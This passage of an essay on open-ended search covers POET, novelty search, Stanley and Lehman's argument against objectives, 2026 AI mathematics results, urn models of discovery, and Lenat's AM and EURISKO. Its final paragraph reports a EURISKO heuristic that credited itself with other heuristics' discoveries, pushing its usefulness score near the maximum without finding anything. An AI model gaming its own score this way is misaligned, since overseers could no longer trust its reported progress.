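The comparison does show that some goals need a detour, at least for this method and this amount of computation. The training method failed on its own but succeeded inside POET, so a network that could cross those courses existed and the method could find it from the right starting point. To show that detours work for any goal a person might choose, an experimenter would have to fix the targets first and count how many each approach reached.

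The comparison also leaves out much of the computation POET used to reach a particular target. Each attempt by the curriculum had as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to that target, including those that had supplied transfers. That is a fair way to compare two routes, but POET found its route while training walkers on up to 20 courses at once, and each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Someone who wanted only that one course would have had to run the whole search, including the branches that didn't help.

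In 2020 the team repeated the comparison with stronger alternatives to POET. They added a second, widely used training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, and a smoother curriculum that raised the target's landscape from flat to full height in steps of 2%. With or without the curriculum, both algorithms could solve courses from early in a POET run but did significantly worse than POET on courses from the middle and the end. This makes it less likely that the first result came from a weak training method. The new targets were again courses that POET had solved, so the selection problem remained.

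### Telling new problems from old ones

The original POET measured the difference between two courses by comparing their settings, such as the height of the stumps. That works only if someone has described every course with the same short list of numbers. The program would need a new measure for mazes and another for driving.

Enhanced POET instead compares how well the walkers do. If the existing walkers rank in a different order on a new course, the course probably requires something different of them. In one of the team's examples, a walker that keeps a leg raised comes last on flat ground, because this wastes energy, but first among high stumps.

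To measure a course, the program tests every current and archived walker on it. It cuts off very low and very high scores, since a walker that fails completely or finds the course trivial has little to learn there. It then turns the scores into ranks and spreads the ranks evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The difference between two courses is the ordinary straight-line distance between their lists of ranks. With three walkers and invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

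| Course | Scores of A, B and C | Ranks as numbers | Distance from flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290, 270, 240 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0 |
| Gentle bumps | 250, 220, 180 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0 |
| High stumps | 60, 120, 210 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 |

The bumps lower every score but leave the order unchanged, so they add nothing new by this measure. The stumps reverse the order.

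This partly answers the complaint that novelty search depends on whoever defined the behaviour. No person has to list the features that matter, because they show up in the walkers' results. The measure still needs a score for ranking the walkers, and it can detect only differences that some existing walker responds to. On the original kind of course, the program also needed about 82% more training to match the variety and difficulty it reached with the hand-made measure.

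The idea also applies to machine learning research, where a new benchmark adds little if it ranks all existing methods in the same order as an older one, even when its questions look very different.

### When the obstacles run out

The ranking measure also made it possible to change the encoding. In the original POET, a course was a short list of settings for stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness, each with a maximum value. The program could combine these obstacles and make them larger, but it could not represent a valley, a slope with steps cut into it, or an overhang. In Enhanced POET, another small neural network draws the landscape by taking a horizontal position and returning the height of the ground there. These networks start simple, so the first courses are flat or sloping, and they gain neurons and connections as the run continues. In principle they can draw any landscape that has one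 height at each point, at any level of detail, though overhangs are still impossible.

Wang and colleagues also needed a way to tell whether a run was still producing anything new. This is difficult without a target, and researchers still disagree about how to define open-endedness, as *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) points out. The team proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the walkers the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and if some walker eventually solves it. The first condition excludes courses that old walkers can already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones.

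The counts for the two versions of POET rose at about the same rate at first. The original version's count flattened after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count kept rising nearly in a straight line until the experiment ended at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. These are medians of five runs of each version.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the old encoding, because it could describe only a few kinds of obstacle and the program gradually used them up. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because Enhanced POET also had a new measure of novelty and a new transfer rule. But the team had tested those two changes separately on the old courses. The new measure only matched the old one and used more computation, while the new transfer rule saved computation but didn't produce harder or more varied courses. The encoding is therefore the most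 likely explanation.

If so, the original POET ran out of courses that its encoding could represent, though many more were possible. Its rules for choosing and training would have kept working with a richer encoding, which is more or less what happened. An automated researcher that stopped finding anything new might likewise have reached only the limit of its encoding.

The slower growth after 30,000 iterations seems to have a different cause. According to the team, the later courses were harder, so the walkers needed more training before a course could produce new ones. They did not publish the data behind this explanation, but if it is right, there was still plenty to discover.

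They also conceded that in such a simple world, it seems inevitable that Enhanced POET will eventually be unable to invent anything new that the walker could physically cross. The count may then flatten too. Better terrain generation cannot prevent this, because the walker's body never changes and some gaps will always be too wide for it to jump. The team saw this as a limit of obstacle courses and called the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". The experiments cannot settle whether it is, because nobody can observe an unlimited run, and 60,000 iterations already took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

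### Limits in the solver

A search can also stall because its solvers stop improving. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, 2022) compared walkers with different networks in Enhanced POET, using half as many active courses as the original experiments. With networks of the original size, the count of solved courses grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. With networks half as wide, the program solved fewer than 80 courses in the whole run. When the networks could gain neurons and connections, the best version kept solving new courses at a steady rate.

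Nasir and colleagues conclude that a network of fixed size eventually lacks the capacity for harder courses, and that enlarging it only delays the stall, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. The most successful version generally used fewer neurons than the others, so size alone cannot explain its advantage. It also used a different training method and transfer rule, and it tested far more walkers. With only two runs of each version, the safest conclusion is that the solver's design affects how long the count keeps rising, even when the encoding stays the same.

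### What a rising count leaves out

ANNECS counts courses that were new to the walkers at the time, but it does not measure whether any single walker is becoming more capable. Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from the first 80 courses of one Enhanced POET run on all 80 courses. Early walkers usually failed on much later courses, as expected, but later walkers also had only limited success on earlier ones. POET had produced a collection of specialists, none of which could solve most of the 80 courses.

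That may be enough for a program meant to collect stepping stones, since a specialist can still be a good starting point for another course. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that a long series of invented problems will produce general ability. Nasir and colleagues, however, found that later walkers coped better with unfamiliar courses, particularly in their best version.

A related objection is that a course can be new and solvable without being interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) added a third condition to the count: a large AI model had to judge each new task interesting compared with earlier ones. The total was still rising when the money for the experiment ran out.

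*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) argues that learning will always level off in a world described by a fixed set of settings. It proposes a richer encoding, in which the search covers all the problems that a computer program can express. This search would have no built-in limit, but most random programs don't run, and most that do pose meaningless problems. The search might also stay in one small region of the space. These difficulties resemble those of the maze without outer walls, on a much larger scale.

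The paper's proposed remedy is to give each candidate problem m a score made of three parts:

score(m) = learning potential + distance from problems already found − distance from chosen examples

The first part favours problems on which the solver can still improve, much like POET's filter for difficulty. The second favours variety. The third keeps the search near a set of useful example problems, which people can change during the run to steer it. Each distance has a weight, and the weights determine how far the search can stray from the examples. The search will find little that its designers had not already thought of if it stays too close, and will fill up with nonsense if it strays too far. The paper gives no method for setting the weights.

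## Do the breakthroughs of real research lie off the path an objective would take?

The experiments with novelty search and POET show that a detour can be necessary in a maze or on an obstacle course. Whether scientists and engineers need such detours is partly a historical question. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book for general readers, Stanley and Lehman claim that scientists and engineers nearly always do, and that the greatest achievements become less likely when someone makes them the objective.

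### The argument of the book

The book treats every achievement as a search. A painter, for example, is looking for one picture among all possible pictures. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An ambitious goal is many steps away from anything people can do now.
2. The discoveries along the way seldom resemble the goal.
3. A measure of progress rewards resemblance to the goal, so it misses those discoveries or marks them down.
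4. Since nobody can tell beforehand which discoveries will matter, it is better to collect whatever is interesting and see where it leads.

The claim about resemblance rests on historical examples. Early computers ran on vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were not thinking of computers. Microwave ovens came out of radar technology. In 1946 Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron, a tube used in radar, had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Stanley and Lehman offer a general hypothesis: "Almost no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind."

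They still think it makes good sense to aim for a modest goal that is only one stepping stone away. They also don't recommend wandering at random, since a person can compare a new idea with what already exists and follow it if it seems to open up possibilities.

The last step of the argument changes the goal of the search from reaching a particular target to finding anything valuable. Stanley and Lehman concede that no method, including novelty search, can reliably reach a particular distant target. In their account, someone who collects stepping stones finds valuable things but can't choose which ones. Someone who would welcome any important discovery can follow this advice more easily than someone who needs a treatment for one disease.

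### Pictures that nobody was looking for

Much of the support for the book's argument comes from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's research group opened in 2007. A visitor selects the pictures they like from a page of small ones, and the site returns a page of slightly altered copies. A small neural network draws each picture point by point, much like the networks that draw the landscapes in Enhanced POET. Visitors can publish their pictures for anyone else to breed from.

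Most pictures that such networks can produce look like nothing in particular, yet visitors found recognisable butterflies, skulls and cars. Stanley bred a car from an alien face that another visitor had published, as the eyes moved down and became wheels. Someone who wanted a car and always chose the most car-like picture would have had no reason to choose the alien face.

Brian Woolley and Stanley tested this in 2011. They took pictures that visitors had bred and had a program try to evolve the same ones, using the same kind of network and scoring each attempt by its resemblance to the target. The program usually failed on the recognisable pictures, although it ran for far more generations than the visitors had needed.

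This is better evidence than the microwave oven because it compares two searches that use the same encoding. But visitors had already found every target, so the comparison favours their way of searching, just as POET's own courses favoured POET. Point-by-point resemblance is also a crude score, because it would hardly reward a promising pair of eye sockets in the wrong place, which a person who wanted a skull might notice.

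The visitors also had goals. Stanley and Lehman accept that each person in such a system may have a personal objective, but they say the system as a whole has none because those objectives differ.

### Four cases from machine learning

Graphics chips fit the argument well. Companies developed them to draw video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic for many points at once, and training a neural network happens to need similar arithmetic. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, on two gaming cards in about six days. A funder in the 1990s who judged every project by its contribution to neural networks would probably not have funded work on more realistic games.

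Part of the route was deliberate, though. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets scientists run general calculations on its graphics chips, and since 2017 it has built circuits specifically for neural networks into some chips. Once people could see the connection, they set ordinary goals and worked toward them. The book allows for this by exempting nearby goals from its argument.

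In 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models, which generate images, using an idea from the physics of systems out of equilibrium, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. The method adds noise to training images step by step until only noise remains, and trains a network to reverse the steps. For about five years, a rival method, the generative adversarial network, produced more convincing images, so a search that kept only the method with the best images would have dropped diffusion. In 2020, Jonathan Ho and colleagues made diffusion competitive.

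The physicists behind the original theory were not trying to make pictures, which supports the claim about resemblance. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, however, turned to physics with a goal already in mind. They wanted a model flexible enough to fit complicated data and still practical to compute with.

ImageNet is harder to reconcile with the book's argument. Fei-Fei Li's group released this large collection of labelled photographs in 2009, and from 2010 an annual competition scored programs on sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong only if the correct label was missing from the program's five best guesses. The winners had error rates of about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. AlexNet brought the rate down to about 15% in 2012, and by 2015 it was below 4%. Entrants were all trying to lower the same error rate, and their results revealed the strength of an approach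 that most of the field had neglected.

That approach predated the competition. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a similar network by 1980, and Yann LeCun was training one to read handwritten digits by 1989. Others kept working on the idea through years when many researchers preferred different methods. ImageNet's score was a very good way to recognise a stepping stone that was ready for use, but it could not have helped the same idea in 1990.

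The Transformer is a mixed case. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues designed it in 2017 for machine translation, and their published version beat the best earlier systems on a standard English–German test. It therefore didn't go through a public period of low scores, unlike in Juneja and colleagues' example. Researchers have since used the design for chatbots, image recognition and predicting the shapes of proteins. Although a benchmark led to the Transformer, most of its value has come from uses the benchmark didn't measure. Vaswani and colleagues foresaw some of these uses, and wrote that they planned to try it on images, audio and video.

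These cases support the claim that important parts of a breakthrough often come from work on something else. They give much less support to the advice to do without objectives, because the people who built radar, gaming chips and translation systems all had objectives. A field can collect stepping stones while each of its members tries to raise a score, provided the scores are different. If every automated researcher worked on the same benchmark, the field would lose that source of variety.

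### The projects that history leaves out

All of this evidence except Woolley and Stanley's experiment comes from successes chosen in hindsight. Suppose 10,000 projects are unrelated to some invention, and 0.2% of them supply a part it later needs. Another 500 projects aim at the invention directly, and 2% of them supply a part. The unrelated projects contribute 20 parts and the directed ones 10. A historian would correctly report that two thirds of the parts came from unrelated work, even though a directed project was ten times as likely to contribute. Lists of famous accidents leave out the 9,980 unrelated projects that supplied no part.

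Hindsight also affects how far back a historian looks. Every invention has a long ancestry, and the hypothesis about prerequisites is bound to look true of ancestors old enough to predate the idea of the invention. The aeroplane is one of the book's examples, since people developed engines without aircraft in mind. But the Wright brothers' mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built the engine that flew in 1903 specifically for their aircraft, so the work immediately before the flight was directed at it.

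Stanley and Lehman can answer many counterexamples by saying that their thesis concerns only distant goals. ImageNet would then count as a nearby goal, since the networks, the chips and the data all existed by 2012. This answer is reasonable, but it requires a way to judge how distant a goal is before the outcome is known. Otherwise every goal that someone reaches by aiming at it will count as close, and nothing could contradict the thesis.

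### Open problems attempted on request

Mathematics is a fairer test, because mathematicians write down their goals and judge their difficulty long before anyone succeeds. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. That makes roughly 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so most of the work was not a search for one object that breaks a rule.

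These searches had a stated target. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell whether some of the other prompts included hints.

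One of the problems was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she said the model's proof relied on a completely new code (a way of representing information) with a strange recursive construction. She had expected a proof to use a different, more natural code. In this case, the model created an unfamiliar intermediate object while aiming at a fixed goal.

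In other proofs, the unexpected part was an existing technique. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He used it in a paper on curvature with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in another paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reported finding the trick and both papers in the model's solutions to two problems that, in his view, could hardly be further apart.

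Sauer's example fits the premise that stepping stones don't resemble the goal, but it goes against the conclusion that a search with a goal will overlook them. The model was trained on a large mathematical literature, an archive of ideas that other people had found for their own reasons. A search that can use such an archive may not need to collect interesting ideas itself, as long as it can match an old idea to a new problem.

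The results also show a difference between having a goal and having a measure of progress, which the book tends to overlook. A conjecture provides only the goal. A half-finished proof has no accuracy score, and a mathematician may spend a week on a lemma (a minor result used in proving a larger one) that looks unrelated to the theorem. A searcher that can reason about why a strange construction might help can keep the goal without relying on a score that could mislead it. The 372 results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that naming an ambitious goal makes it harder to reach, but they provide much less evidence about whether rewarding each small gain on a benchmark does harm.

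Mathematicians had thought these goals were distant, but the typical solution took hours. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the solved problems among the 500 that AI models ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics. A problem that is distant for people can be close for a system that knows more techniques and can test them quickly. Hundreds of cases now contradict Stanley and Lehman's thesis if they mean distance for the people who posed the problem. If they mean distance for whoever is searching, these cases don't refute the thesis, but it applies to fewer goals as the searchers improve.

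The model produced no publishable result on about nine in ten of the problems. Some of those may need an idea that looks irrelevant today, or may just need more computation. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), the October release contained no solution to any of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude, Anthropic's model, to prove the most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage, reads the announcement partly as a record of interaction between man and machine. He could not say how much of Alpöge's success with AI came from skill in steering it and how much from better models and more computing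 power. Either way, Alpöge was pursuing a goal that Bernhard Riemann had stated in 1859.

### A record that rests on an old detour

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. A geometric rule can generate new solutions in whole numbers or fractions from a few known ones, and the curve's rank is the number of independent solutions that generate infinitely many others this way. Curves of high rank are extremely hard to find. In 2024 Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29, the first improvement on the record in eighteen years.

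Epoch AI, a research group, then added finding a curve of rank 30 to a list of open problems for AI systems. In *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, it hoped that an AI system would succeed only through a useful new idea. In August 2026 Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, found curves of rank at least 30 and then at least 31. Bischoff (2026), in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, contrasts the days Claude needed with the years mathematicians had spent. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li (2026), in *Rank ≥ 32*, have since listed 32 independent solutions for another curve.

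The 2026 searches reused a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, so they didn't need the new idea Epoch AI had hoped for. Elkies wasn't trying to break rank records when he developed the technique, according to Quanta Magazine. This is close to the pattern in the book, where someone working on something else produces what a later search needs. But the later search had a very plain objective, a number to beat, and it worked quickly.

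Undirected or differently directed work supplied the technique, and directed work exploited it. This division of labour seems more plausible than either extreme. We can't tell from this case how long such exploitation can go on, because three more steps in rank are little evidence about whether the technique will ever reach 40.

### Fixing the end point and leaving the route free

In *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried directed search in electronic design automation, the software engineers use to design chips. One faculty member and seven students ran eight trials. They told AI agents what would count as success, left the choice of algorithm largely to the agents, and kept the judging separate. An agent could keep a correct partial result but had to continue. In some prompts, the researchers stated that familiar approaches could not reach the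 goal, to push the agent towards less obvious ones. They tested the final result, so individual steps did not have to score better than the ones before.

In one trial, the agents had to connect points with a tree of horizontal and vertical wires. Sharing wires reduces their total length but can lengthen the path from the root to a given point. A counterexample ruled out one attempt, but 53 minutes later the agents had a construction that keeps both lengths within twice their lower bounds. They found it within 4.8 hours. Two parallel searches for a fast exact solution were still unresolved after about 19 and 22 hours.

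Agents also did well on other narrow questions. By tracing how an existing program worked, they proved that it could drop 9 of its 40 operations for simplifying circuits. On 66 test circuits, removing them saved computation and left the outputs unchanged.

The most ambitious practical goal was to improve a complete placement program, which decides where each component sits on a chip. The agents produced theorems and working parts of the program, but the whole program missed its target of a 5% improvement on both sets of benchmarks. In another trial, agents replaced parts of a circuit with equivalents to improve an estimate of its physical performance. They optimised the estimate exactly, but the physical design could still get worse. A less direct approach wouldn't have helped there, because the estimate measured the wrong thing.

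The split between narrow and whole-tool goals looks like the one the book predicts, but strong competition could also explain it. Specialists have been improving placement programs for years, so a new one has to beat very good rivals, however many steps are involved. Zhu and colleagues treat competition and mathematical difficulty as separate obstacles. Eight trials by one group are not enough to show which matters more, and in either case we would expect neglected local questions to be solved first.

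People also redirected some of the searches. In a trial on making circuits faster, attempts to predict the timing of each change gave no stable gain. A person suggested evaluating groups of alternatives together, and that worked. A similar suggestion in another trial didn't improve the results.

### What a conjecture already contains

The agents made progress even though some of the students in these trials had never completed a research project. Zhu and colleagues caution that the agents still started with a good deal of expert knowledge, which was built into the question, the code and the benchmarks.

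The same is true of a famous conjecture. In Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton calls open problems a resource that mathematicians have built up over decades or even centuries, and Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Subhash Khot had to formulate the Unique Games Conjecture before anyone could ask a model to prove it. A conjecture comes with the definitions needed to state it, an expert's guess that it is true or at least worth settling, and usually published partial results. A search for a proof therefore starts with an encoding and a promising place to look that other people have already chosen.

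The statement of a conjecture probably doesn't contain all the stepping stones to its proof. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. The model that helped prove it could draw on techniques developed since then. Moshkovitz's account of the Unique Games proof suggests that a system can also build a missing part for itself. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on mathematics from before a certain date and give it conjectures that people settled afterwards. If its success fell sharply as the date moved back, the earlier literature would explain most of that success.

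Machine learning has fewer goals of this kind. "Find a better way to learn" doesn't specify the data, the budget or what counts as better, and a benchmark that specifies all three may reward the wrong thing. But a field can be open to directed search without having famous conjectures. Zhu and colleagues classified 2,380 core papers on chip-design software and found that 97.7% could be evaluated entirely on a computer. These included 536 papers that introduced a new objective, constraint or problem. An agent could therefore propose a new problem and test its own solution entirely on a computer, although it would take more than such a test to show that the problem matters to chip designers.

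Directed searches can also produce stepping stones. OpenAI's results include a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues say this proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers cite the model's proof that the Riemann hypothesis has no exceptions in a large part of the region where it might have failed. People may find it harder to build on this work. Aaronson quotes Moshkovitz as saying that the Unique Games paper is impossible to read without help from AI.

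## When does a search for new combinations run out?

Some of OpenAI's new proofs already serve as parts of other proofs. If this kept happening, each discovery would leave mathematicians and their programs with more to work on than before. But a long run of successes can also come from slowly using up a large supply of ideas, and the two cases may look similar for a while. A few simple models show how they eventually differ.

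### Drawing from a fixed stock

Suppose a field contains N ideas and no discovery ever adds to them. A searcher draws one idea at random each time and keeps no record, so it may draw the same idea again. It misses any particular idea on one draw with probability 1 − 1/N, and on all of t draws with probability (1 − 1/N)ᵗ. The expected number of distinct finds is therefore:

D(t) = N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵗ)

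With N = 1,000, the searcher finds about 632 different ideas in its first 1,000 draws and about 993 in 5,000. By then, fewer than one draw in a hundred produces anything new. A searcher that remembered every draw could exhaust all 1,000 ideas in 1,000 draws.

Favouring popular ideas makes this worse. Suppose 100 popular ideas receive 90% of the draws and the other 900 share the rest. The searcher then finds only about 195 different ideas in 1,000 draws and 484 in 5,000. Any uneven preference lowers the expected total, because most of the extra draws on a popular idea only repeat it.

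The rate of repeats can also lead the searcher to underestimate how much is left. After 5,000 draws, it has missed more than half of the stock, yet about 94% of its new draws repeat something it already has. If every item were equally likely to be drawn, that rate would mean it had found about 94% of the stock.

### Discoveries that add possibilities

Tria and colleagues modelled a space of possibilities that grows as people explore it, using an urn of balls in which each colour stands for an idea, a song or a word. At every step, someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls, each in a different new colour. So ρ sets how strongly the process favours familiar things, and ν + 1 is the number of possibilities that each novelty opens.

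The first draw of a colour uses up one untried colour and adds ν + 1, a net gain of ν. If the urn started with N₀ balls, all of different colours, then after t draws and D distinct finds the chance that the next draw is new is:

(N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + ρt + (ν + 1)D)

The top line counts the untried balls and the bottom line counts all the balls. What happens in the long run depends on which parameter is larger:

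- If ν is greater than ρ, the number of finds grows in proportion to the number of draws. With ν = 4 and ρ = 2, for example, about 40% of draws are eventually new.
- If ν is positive but less than ρ, the number of finds grows as t raised to the power ν/ρ, which is below one.

With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, the exponent is 0.5. A searcher then needs 100 times as many draws to get 10 times as many finds.

Even in this slower case, the urn never runs out of untried colours. Their number rises with every discovery, but copies of familiar colours accumulate faster, so untried colours make up a shrinking share of the urn. A falling rate of discovery therefore does not by itself show that possibilities are running low.

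If ν = 0, each find opens up just one new possibility to replace itself, and the number of finds grows logarithmically. Loreto and colleagues point out that Hoppe's older urn model also grows this way, because in it one novelty doesn't lead to another. The table compares three growth patterns, each scaled to give 10 finds after 100 draws.

| Pattern of growth | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
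|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Power of 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Linear | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

We can't distinguish between them from the total after 100 draws, so a short record of successes would be weak evidence of which pattern an automated researcher was following.

Tria and colleagues compared their model with records of the words in texts, the songs people played online, the Wikipedia pages they edited and the tags they gave to photographs and other items. In all four, the number of distinct items grew as a power of the total number recorded, with an exponent below one. Items on related themes also clustered in time more than they did after the team shuffled the records, as we would expect if one novelty leads to another.

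This is only indirect evidence for an expanding space, because Tria and colleagues observed what people did but not what each novelty had made possible. Many of the novelties were also new only to the person who encountered them. Someone who listens to a band for the first time has found music that already existed, and a very large fixed catalogue, explored unevenly, could produce a similar curve for a long time. The records are therefore weak evidence about whether ν or ρ is larger in research.

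### When a chain of discoveries continues

The urn model leaves out failed experiments, and a rough calculation shows why they matter. Suppose each discovery opens m candidates, and each candidate succeeds with probability p. A discovery then leads to mp further discoveries on average, so the chain can be expected to continue only if mp exceeds 1.

If m = 20 and the success rate p is 0.06, each discovery leads to an average of 1.2 others. The number of discoveries then grows each round, reaching about 6.2 on average in the tenth. If p is 0.04, each discovery leads to an average of only 0.8 others, and the number declines to about 0.1 by the tenth round. The whole chain then yields five discoveries on average, including the one that started it.

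Even with an average of 1.2, about two thirds of the chains that start from a single discovery die out, usually because of bad luck in the first few rounds. If ten unrelated discoveries each start a chain, the chance that all ten die out is about 2%. This is a reason to keep several lines of work going, even when one looks best.

The calculation assumes that m and p stay constant, that different discoveries do not lead to the same candidates, and that the searcher can test every candidate. If the searcher can test only 15 of the 20 candidates, the average falls to 0.9 even at p = 0.06, and the chain will die out although the candidates are as good as before.

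### Weitzman's limit

The capacity to test ideas is central to Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth*. In his model, researchers produce new ideas by recombining old ones, much as an agricultural station crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. If the example from *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* continues and 1% of new pairs are still good, the stock of ideas grows from 210 after two rounds to roughly 320, 610, 1,900 and 19,000 over the next four. The last round requires about 1.7 million tests. If researchers can test only 10,000 pairs a round, they will add about 100 ideas a round, however many pairs remain untested.

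### Three causes of stagnation

These models suggest three reasons why a search might stall, and each calls for a different remedy.

One reason a search runs out is that its encoding is limited. The search has found nearly everything the encoding can express, as seems to have happened when the original POET ran out of new obstacle courses. More computing power won't help for long, and other searches using the same encoding should stall at about the same point. A richer encoding should let the search find new combinations again.

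A search can also run out because the searcher has narrow habits, like the one that kept returning to 100 popular ideas. Language models that tend to propose similar research ideas would have this problem. A searcher with different habits should quickly find things the first one missed, even with the same encoding and budget.

Third, a search can slow because each new find takes a larger experiment, more failed attempts or longer checking than the last, even though good ideas remain within the searcher's reach. A shortage of computing power for experiments is one cause. More money would restore the pace for a time, but each find would still cost more than the one before.

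In practice the causes overlap. An awkward encoding, for example, can increase the number of failed attempts. One of the earliest automated discovery programs stalled, and any of the three causes could explain why.

### AM and the short Lisp program

AM, a program Douglas Lenat finished in 1976, invented mathematical concepts and made conjectures about them, starting from about a hundred simple ideas such as sets. It used roughly 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try and judging what was interesting. Lenat (1977) reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

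AM built some of these concepts from its own earlier discoveries. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traces how it reached the prime numbers. One heuristic looked for concepts whose examples partly overlapped. AM found that some ways of factorising a number were pairs, defined those as a separate group, and reached the primes by looking at which numbers factorised this way. Another heuristic restricted an existing operation to an interesting special case. AM used it to restrict addition to primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

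AM's useful discoveries then became rarer. Lenat at first thought that AM needed new heuristics for the new fields it had entered. He later put more weight on how AM encoded concepts. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) explains that AM defined each concept as a small Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. To generalise "set of sets", AM could replace the word "set" in the program with "list". Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short program often produced another meaningful concept.

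As AM built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same small changes then seldom produced anything useful. In the branching calculation, this would be a fall in p.

Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) argues that the encoding was crucial both to AM's success and to the difficulty of extending its method. POET had a different kind of limit, since its settings could not describe a valley. Lisp could express far more mathematics than AM found, but the useful concepts were no longer one small change away from those AM already had. The adjacent possible therefore depends partly on how a program represents concepts.

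### EURISKO changes the encoding

EURISKO, Lenat's next program, could also revise its heuristics. The first attempts went badly because many heuristics contained more than a page of code. Lenat gradually split each one into many small labelled fields, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. The same operations that had failed on the long versions then began to produce useful heuristics.

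This is the best evidence for the diagnosis, since the search recovered when the encoding changed. But the work took about six years, and Lenat didn't run a comparison in which only the encoding differed.

EURISKO's best-known success came in a 1981 tournament of Traveller TCS, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships under a long rulebook. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. Lenat had reviewed the results about every 12 hours of running time, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%.

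In one run, EURISKO ran out of things to try in Traveller, and its list of tasks for the game shrank until the program merged it with a general list for games. When the organisers changed the rules for 1982, EURISKO found another winning fleet, this time of fast ships with no armour. It had used up much of what it could find under the old rules, and the new ones gave it more to explore.

Its success rate also varied greatly between fields. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and judged 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. In the design of three-dimensional computer chips, only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. If every interesting find could start further work, each find would have to lead to, on average, more than 5 new candidates in mathematics and more than 500 in chip design for the search to continue.

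### Other explanations for AM

Haase, who rebuilt much of this work at MIT, argued in an earlier memo, also called *Discovery Systems* (1986), that AM's way of forming new concepts mattered at least as much as the encoding. A program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts to make more.

One of AM's most productive operations failed this test. It replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, T, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. Lenat recognised these rows of Ts as numbers and named them accordingly. The operation could not build on this new concept, because it could only detect simple differences between lists, such as the order of their items, and a row of identical symbols has none. AM used the operation once, though other heuristics could still work with numbers.

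AM's heuristics may also have kept its search narrow. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* (2000), found that 33 of the 43 heuristics AM used to judge a concept's interest derived that interest from something else. For example, if a user showed interest in a concept by naming it, AM would develop ideas around it. This helped AM follow promising leads, but it also makes it hard to know what AM would have found without Lenat's guidance.

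A faulty score can also narrow a search. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, describes a EURISKO heuristic that added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something. Its usefulness score rose almost to the maximum, although it had discovered nothing important.

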